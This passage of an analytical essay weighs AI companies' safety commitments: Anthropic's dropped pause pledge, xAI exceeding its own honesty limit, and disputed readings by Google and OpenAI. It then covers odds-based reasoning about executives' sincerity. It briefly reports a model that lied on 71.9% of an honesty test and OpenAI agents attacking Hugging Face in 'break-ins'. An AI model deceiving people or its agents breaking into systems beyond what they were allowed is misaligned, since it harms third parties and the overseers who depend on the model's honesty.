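Anthropic's change is closer to a broken commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

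Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company alone might not be able to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

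Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on an exception in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed this if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore argue that its pledge had been conditional for some time. But many people thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct them. Altman's Senate answer about equity likewise left a mistaken impression uncorrected. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

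The change has a reasonable defence. Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would probably not pause than to leave in place a promise it didn't expect to keep. The company also kept the safeguards it had already built. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy had put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that a model was not dangerous, because finding otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown, though he did not think they had given in. OpenAI faced a similar temptation in August 2026, and it deserves credit for saying that it could not rule out the highest risk level for Astra.

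The clearest breach came from xAI. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a full safety framework in which it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replied that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks themselves.

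Two cases from February 2026 are less clear. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. It then released a version of its Deep Think mode without publishing a new evaluation, although the mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had run further checks. A week afterwards it released a newer model, and Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on that model from the start. If Google ran the further checks before launching Deep Think, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update but failed to show that it had.

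OpenAI's case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against a model with that rating acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear.

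By the same standard, xAI exceeded a numerical limit, Anthropic openly withdrew a pledge, and Google and OpenAI interpreted their own rules in their own favor. OpenAI's conduct here was fairly ordinary for the industry. That makes it weaker evidence about Altman in particular, but no more acceptable. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for violations, so we can't tell from these cases how often AI companies follow their rules without anyone noticing.

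### What companies did after the Business Roundtable statement

Large companies outside AI have also made broad promises. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to deliver value to all stakeholders, including employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. A year later the Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, wrote that the companies had held to their commitments.

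Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had signed. After two years, most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. All the companies still paid directors in ways that tied their interests to shareholder value, and none based that pay on how well the company treated other stakeholders.

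The best evidence is how 26 of the companies responded when shareholders asked them to act on the statement. All 26 opposed the proposals. Most said explicitly that signing had not required any such changes, and none accepted that it had. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was mostly for show.

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), a research summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, acknowledges that the researchers were not neutral, since they had already called the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement a public-relations move in earlier work. They also studied governance documents, which can miss changes in how a company treats people, because it can raise wages without rewriting its bylaws. Some of the companies may have believed that they already treated stakeholders well. If so, they meant the statement as a description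 of themselves, though the public had reason to read it as a promise to change.

OpenAI's duty to put its mission first on safety looks stronger than the 128 companies' commitments, because OpenAI wrote it into its certificate of incorporation. Those companies made almost no changes of that kind.

### Whether deceptive executives sound different

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tested whether executives' word choice reveals deception, which could spare readers this checking. They used transcripts of American companies' quarterly earnings calls from 2003 to 2007 and labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to the accounts under discussion. They then compared the words executives had used in deceptive calls with those in other calls.

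Chief executives on the deceptive calls appealed more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", and used fewer words expressing anxiety. They also used extremely positive words more often. Stanford GSB (2010) gives the example of "fantastic" instead of "good".

The models beat guessing by 6 to 16 percentage points. Given one deceptive call and one honest call, they ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious 57% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help a regulator decide which of several thousand companies to examine first.

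The study's method helps very little in judging one person. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 calls by chief executives. Under one of the study's stricter labels, about 79 would count as deceptive. If the regulator picks out the 100 most suspicious calls, about 15 will be deceptive and 85 honest, and the other 64 deceptive calls will be missed. The chance that a call is deceptive is therefore about 15% if it is picked out, compared with about 8% across all calls.

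Even those figures may be generous, because Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that the executives knew the accounts were wrong, and they admitted in an earlier draft that they were not completely certain of this. The method fits Altman especially badly because he mostly talks about plans and forecasts in interviews, while the study concerned executives discussing accounts that later proved wrong. If he often says "you know", that is probably a habit of speech rather than a sign of deception.

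Newer tools may do better. *CEOs beware* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported on a study in which researchers used large language models to infer when executives were not being forthcoming. But deception is uncommon enough that even a much better detector could flag more honest calls than deceptive ones. If it caught 80% of the deceptive calls and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones, about 59% of the calls it flagged would be honest.

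### Which commitments last

| Commitment | Terms | Who could punish a breach | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business Roundtable: value for all stakeholders (2019) | No measure or deadline | Nobody | Little sign of change in companies' governance documents |
| OpenAI: compute for superalignment (2023) | 20% of its compute at the time | Nobody outside OpenAI | Apparently broken within a year |
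| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | Detailed for early levels, vague for later ones | Nobody outside Anthropic | Dropped in 2026 |
| xAI: no model that lies too often (2025) | 50% on a named test | Nobody outside xAI | Exceeded after a week |
| Anthropic: safeguards against chemical and biological weapons (2025) | Defined in detail | Nobody outside Anthropic at first | Kept in the 2026 revision |
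| OpenAI: a second director who serves only on the foundation's board (2025) | One person, within a year | California's attorney general | Met about six weeks early |

Six examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that precise terms are not enough to ensure a company keeps its promises. Specific, dated promises are easier to check, which is why outsiders could catch xAI so quickly. Companies are more likely to keep them when someone outside can enforce them or when doing so requires little sacrifice. Anthropic had already built its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost, but a pause could have lost it its place among the leading developers.

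Enforcement works only if the penalty is large enough. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. But Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earned every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Enforcement can also lead companies to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with it and left its more detailed policy voluntary. Anthropic can revise the voluntary policy at any time, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

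OpenAI kept one of its two promises in the table and apparently broke the other, with Altman in charge throughout. Appointing one director was very easy, and California could have taken the company to court if it had not done so. The compute pledge was expensive to keep, and no outsider could check whether OpenAI was keeping it. When Altman makes a new promise, it is therefore worth finding out how hard it would be for OpenAI to keep, who could detect a breach and what they could do about it.

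## Combining the evidence into a judgement

OpenAI's record is mixed. In 2026 the company gave up a finished model that fell short of its safety standard, but it had apparently broken its 2023 compute pledge. Someone deciding whether to buy its shares, work there or regulate it still has to judge what it would do under pressure. Nothing in the record proves this, so the judgement should be a degree of belief.

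### Updating by odds

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) explains that you revise the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

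Evidence can fit a claim without supporting it. In a problem from the same lecture, two people left blood at a crime scene. One had type O, which 60% of the population has, and the other had type AB, which 1% has. A suspect named Oliver has type O. If he was there, the chance that the other person had type AB is 1%. If he wasn't, the chance that two strangers would have one of each type is 1.2%. The match is therefore slight evidence that Oliver wasn't there, with a ratio of 1% to 1.2%, or about 0.8. For a suspect with type AB, the same reasoning gives a ratio of 50 in favor of his having been there. Many executives' assurances resemble the match with Oliver's blood, because they fit the claim that the speaker is sincere, but insincere speakers would give them about as often.

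### A worked example

One hypothesis is that OpenAI would give up substantial revenue (at least a tenth of a year's sales) for safety. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of how OpenAI would behave.

The estimate starts at even odds, or 50%. The first piece of evidence is a reassuring interview, such as the one in which Altman told Fortune that safety had to set the company's pace. If the head of a company that would give up the money has a 90% chance of saying this, and the head of one that wouldn't has a 75% chance, the ratio is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2. The odds rise from 1 to 1.2, which is a probability of 55%.

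A reader learns little from an assurance that nearly every executive in Altman's position would give, and would have learned much more if he had not given it. On the same figures, the first chief executive would fail to give the assurance 10% of the time and the second 25% of the time, a ratio of 0.4, so its absence would lower the probability from 50% to 29%.

Now suppose the company delays a product at great cost, for no apparent reason except safety. If a company that would give up the money does this 40% of the time and one that wouldn't does it 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds rise from 1.2 to 1.2 × 4 = 4.8, a probability of about 83%.

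Other likely motives make this evidence much weaker. Lawsuits and angry staff would make both kinds of company more likely to delay, perhaps 60% and 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.5, the odds to 1.8 and the probability to 64%. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was closer to this second case.

Evidence against the hypothesis works the same way. If a company that would give up revenue is half as likely to break a pledge like OpenAI's compute pledge as one that wouldn't, the ratio is 0.5. The odds would then fall from 1.8 to 0.9, a probability of 47%, which is slightly below where the reader started.

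The starting point can matter as much as the evidence. This table leaves out the broken pledge:

| Starting belief | After the interview | After a delay with no other likely motive | After a delay with other likely motives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 23% | 55% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 83% | 64% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% | 88% |

Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about OpenAI. A reasonable basis for the starting odds is how often similar companies have made similar sacrifices, if that is known. When the starting odds are very low, even strong evidence can leave a claim improbable. For the same reason, if few earnings calls are deceptive, a good deception detector could still flag more honest calls than deceptive ones.

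Nobody can measure these ratios for a chief executive, so a range is more honest than a single figure. If the ratio for the delay could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3, a reader who started at 50% and also counted the interview should end up between 59% and 78%. The physicist David MacKay thought juries should multiply carefully judged ratios, but others distrust the method, and British appeal judges once overturned a verdict because the jurors had been taught to use it with DNA evidence. Writing the numbers down is useful mainly because it makes a reader estimate how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, which most commentary on OpenAI leaves out.

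### How these judgements go wrong

Ten articles about one interview are evidence of only one interview. If a reader gave each article a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and multiplied them, a 50% probability would rise to 86%, more than the interview and the costly delay together justified. Multiplying works only when the pieces of evidence are independent in the sense that, if you already knew whether the hypothesis was true, learning one piece wouldn't help you predict another.

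People are bad at noticing when evidence overlaps. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to guess how many items were in an imaginary container, using estimates from four computers. One group saw the first computer's estimate, and each of the other three averaged with it. If the first computer's estimate was 200 and the others were 100 each, the best guess would be their average, 125, but this group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, which average about 163. Many participants took such reports more or less at face value, and paying them more for accuracy didn't help. The same happened with newspaper articles about overlapping economic forecasts.

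A reader can catch this mistake by tracing each report to its origin and counting how many lead to the same leak, memo or meeting. Separate events can also provide overlapping evidence. OpenAI's delays in the summer and autumn of 2026 all followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which made each delay more likely, so three delays provide less than three times the evidence of one.

Hindsight affects which quotations people choose. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes experiments in which people read a short summary of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance. Others, who were also told that the British had won, judged that the other facts had made this 57% likely. Across several such experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled how probable it seemed, and warning people about the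 effect didn't remove it.

A writer who knows that OpenAI sells ads will naturally pick out Altman's remark that they were a "last resort". Someone writing in 2025 would have had no reason to prefer it to "I wouldn't say never", his answer to the Senate. If every quotation in an article points towards what later happened, the writer probably chose them afterwards. It is safer to collect everything the person said on the subject over a fixed period. The Center for the Study of Intelligence also suggests asking whether you would have been surprised if the opposite had happened.

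Outsiders also tend to mistake muddle for planning. According to *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), people underestimate how much of what governments and other groups do comes from accidents, blunders and bargaining between departments. During the Second World War, Londoners found patterns in where German bombs fell and used them to decide where to live, though the hits were close to random. OpenAI's finance chief may simply have spoken loosely when she suggested a federal backstop in 2025, though a suspicious reader could have taken her suggestion, and Altman's disowning it the next day, for a planned test of public opinion. An account that treats every mistake at OpenAI as part of Altman's strategy probably fails to distinguish the company from Altman himself.

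Another error is to hold someone to a promise he never made. Usually the critic can't name the act or the date that would have broken it. Altman's "soft promise" to ask an AGI how to earn investors a return had no deadline and no amount, so OpenAI can't be late in keeping it. Even when someone clearly and sincerely states an intention, he may not follow through. *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Klass and Ayres, 2006) proposes that courts should normally interpret a statement of intent as a claim that the speaker is at least 50% likely to carry it out. A company that sincerely announced ten plans, each with a 60% chance of going ahead, should expect to drop four.

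Dislike and admiration can distort every number in the calculation. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) found in *The Price of Peace* that how people read a costly signal between countries depends partly on whether it fits what they already believe. In an example from the Center for the Study of Intelligence, Egyptians and Israelis in the peace talks of 1978 and 1979 each attributed their own willingness to make peace to good character and the other side's to pressure. A critic of OpenAI does the same if he blames the broken compute pledge on Altman's character and credits the shelved model to the lawyers, as does an admirer who blames the broken pledge on pressure and credits the shelved model to Altman's character.

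You can check this with arithmetic. If releasing a model on time would lower your opinion of OpenAI's caution, delaying it has to raise your opinion at least a little. If your opinion would fall either way, you had already made up your mind. You can also imagine that Anthropic had done the same thing and see whether the ratio changes.

### Telling a change of mind from insincerity

People readily mistake a change of mind for hypocrisy. Fritz's *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* reviews 15 experiments about leaders who took a moral position and later abandoned it. In 11 of them, participants judged these leaders significantly more hypocritical. According to the British Psychological Society, even participants who agreed with the new position judged them this way, and the experiments included business leaders.

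Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie* explains that a broken promise is legally fraud only if the speaker already intended to break it when making it, and that courts won't infer that intent from the breach alone. Klass and Ayres (2004), in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, explain that this is because someone who meant to keep a promise may have changed their mind later.

Four questions help to tell the two apart. Was the reason for the change public, so that others could check it? Did it come before the change, or did the speaker find it afterwards? Did changing cost him anything? And would the same reason have applied earlier, when he held the opposite view? If it would have, something else probably changed his mind. Here are the answers for two of OpenAI's biggest changes:

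| Question | Setting up a for-profit company (2019) | Selling ads (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the reason public? | Not until 2019, though the founders had discussed it privately since 2017 | Yes: OpenAI spoke of wider access, and its finance chief also of needing a strong business |
| Did it come first? | Yes, according to the founders' emails | Partly. Altman praised Instagram's ads in June 2025, but internal documents had reportedly pointed to ads by April |
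| Did the change cost anything? | Some of the moral high ground that Brockman called OpenAI's biggest tool | Some criticism, but it brought in revenue |
| Would the reason have applied earlier? | Much less in 2015, when the founders expected to spend little | Wider access would have; bills of this size would not |

The 2019 change looks like a real change of mind that OpenAI was slow to disclose. Altman probably did come to like ads more, but OpenAI also needed the money. Neither case makes his earlier statements lies. A person can sincerely change his mind for a reason he would rather not give, such as running short of cash. A poor result on the four questions should therefore lower a reader's confidence, but it doesn't settle the matter.

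Fritz also suggests looking at how quickly and how often someone has changed position. Altman's account of what AGI means does badly on both counts, since it moved from literal to "spiritual" within days.

Watching Altman explain himself on video is unlikely to add much evidence. Fritz cites research in which people correctly told lies from truth only 54% of the time. If people are equally good at recognizing lies and truths, an impression that a speaker is sincere has a likelihood ratio of 54 to 46, or about 1.2, the same as the reassuring interview in the worked example.

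### Whether intentions matter at all

Altman has argued against relying on his intentions. "No one person should be trusted here," he told a conference in June 2023, according to TIME's *CEO of the Year* (2023), adding that it was important that the board could fire him. A stronger view is that only incentives and constraints matter. If anyone running OpenAI would respond to its bills, rivals and investors in much the same way, asking whether Altman is sincere is a waste of time. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes leaders who admit that AI could be catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. Competition can explain this behavior even if none of them is a hypocrite.

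In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato similarly argues that great powers can't be confident of each other's intentions, because governments keep their plans secret, have reasons to misrepresent them and can change them. Past behaviour is a good guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. That is a serious problem for judging OpenAI by its early years, since Altman now runs a company worth over a trillion dollars rather than a small laboratory.

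Much of this is right. Incentives are usually easier to see than intentions and tend to last longer, so a forecast should start with them. The worked example already accounts for incentives by lowering the delay's ratio from 4 to 1.5 when the company had commercial and legal reasons to delay anyway.

Constraints work only if someone is willing to enforce them. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 Altman recalled his remark that the board could fire him and said, "The board did that." But to predict his quick return, you had to know what employees, investors and directors wanted as well as what powers the board had.

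Leaders also help choose their own incentives. OpenAI adopted a profit cap, loosened it and finally abolished it. A leader could instead accept tighter limits. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make it difficult or impossible for a country to do what its rivals fear. OpenAI could do something similar by giving an outside body the final say over releases. Accepting such a limit would be good evidence of its leaders' intentions, and the limit would still hold if they later changed their minds.

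Intentions matter most when the incentives are unclear. Nearly any company will hold back a release that would almost certainly bring ruinous lawsuits. With advanced AI, nobody can say with much confidence how likely a disaster is or what it would cost the company, so the decision depends more on how much risk the people in charge will accept.

Rosato's pessimism is also disputed. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues responded to his argument about countries in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), and *Against Optimism* sets out the opposing view that several weak clues can be reliable together. Five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 50% probability to 88%, though clues about one company are rarely independent. Outsiders can also learn more about a company than about a great power. A court made OpenAI's founders hand over their private papers, but no court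 could make the Chinese government do so.

### A checklist for the next statement

The questions below apply to any executive. The right-hand column tests them on a remark from October 2026, when AI companies were signing up to President Trump's voluntary safety pact. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman thought people would have to accept some harmful uses of AI but should not accept "catastrophic risks".

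| Question | Altman's remark |
| --- | --- |
| What exactly did he say, and in what setting? | The headline quotes only two words, so find the whole answer |
| Is it a fact, a forecast, a preference, a plan, a promise or sales talk? | A preference about which risks people should accept |
| What would contradict it, and by when? | Releasing a model that OpenAI itself thought could cause a catastrophe, if he said where "bad" ends and "catastrophic" begins |
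| What do records, contracts and products show? | Compare it with the danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and with what the company releases |
| What does he gain if people believe him? | More patience with the harm that people do using OpenAI's products |
| Who could catch him acting against it, and make that expensive? | Nobody under a voluntary pact, though a state could sue over actual harm |
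| Has he changed his position? If so, how does he do on the four questions? | In September he said OpenAI would not "put the world in harm's way", which is compatible if he meant catastrophes |
| What else would explain the statement? | OpenAI was facing criticism over its agents' break-ins |
| How likely is it that he would say this without meaning it? | Almost as likely as if he did mean it, so the ratio is close to 1 |
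| Would you judge it the same way from someone you liked more, or less? | Put Amodei's name in place of Altman's and see |
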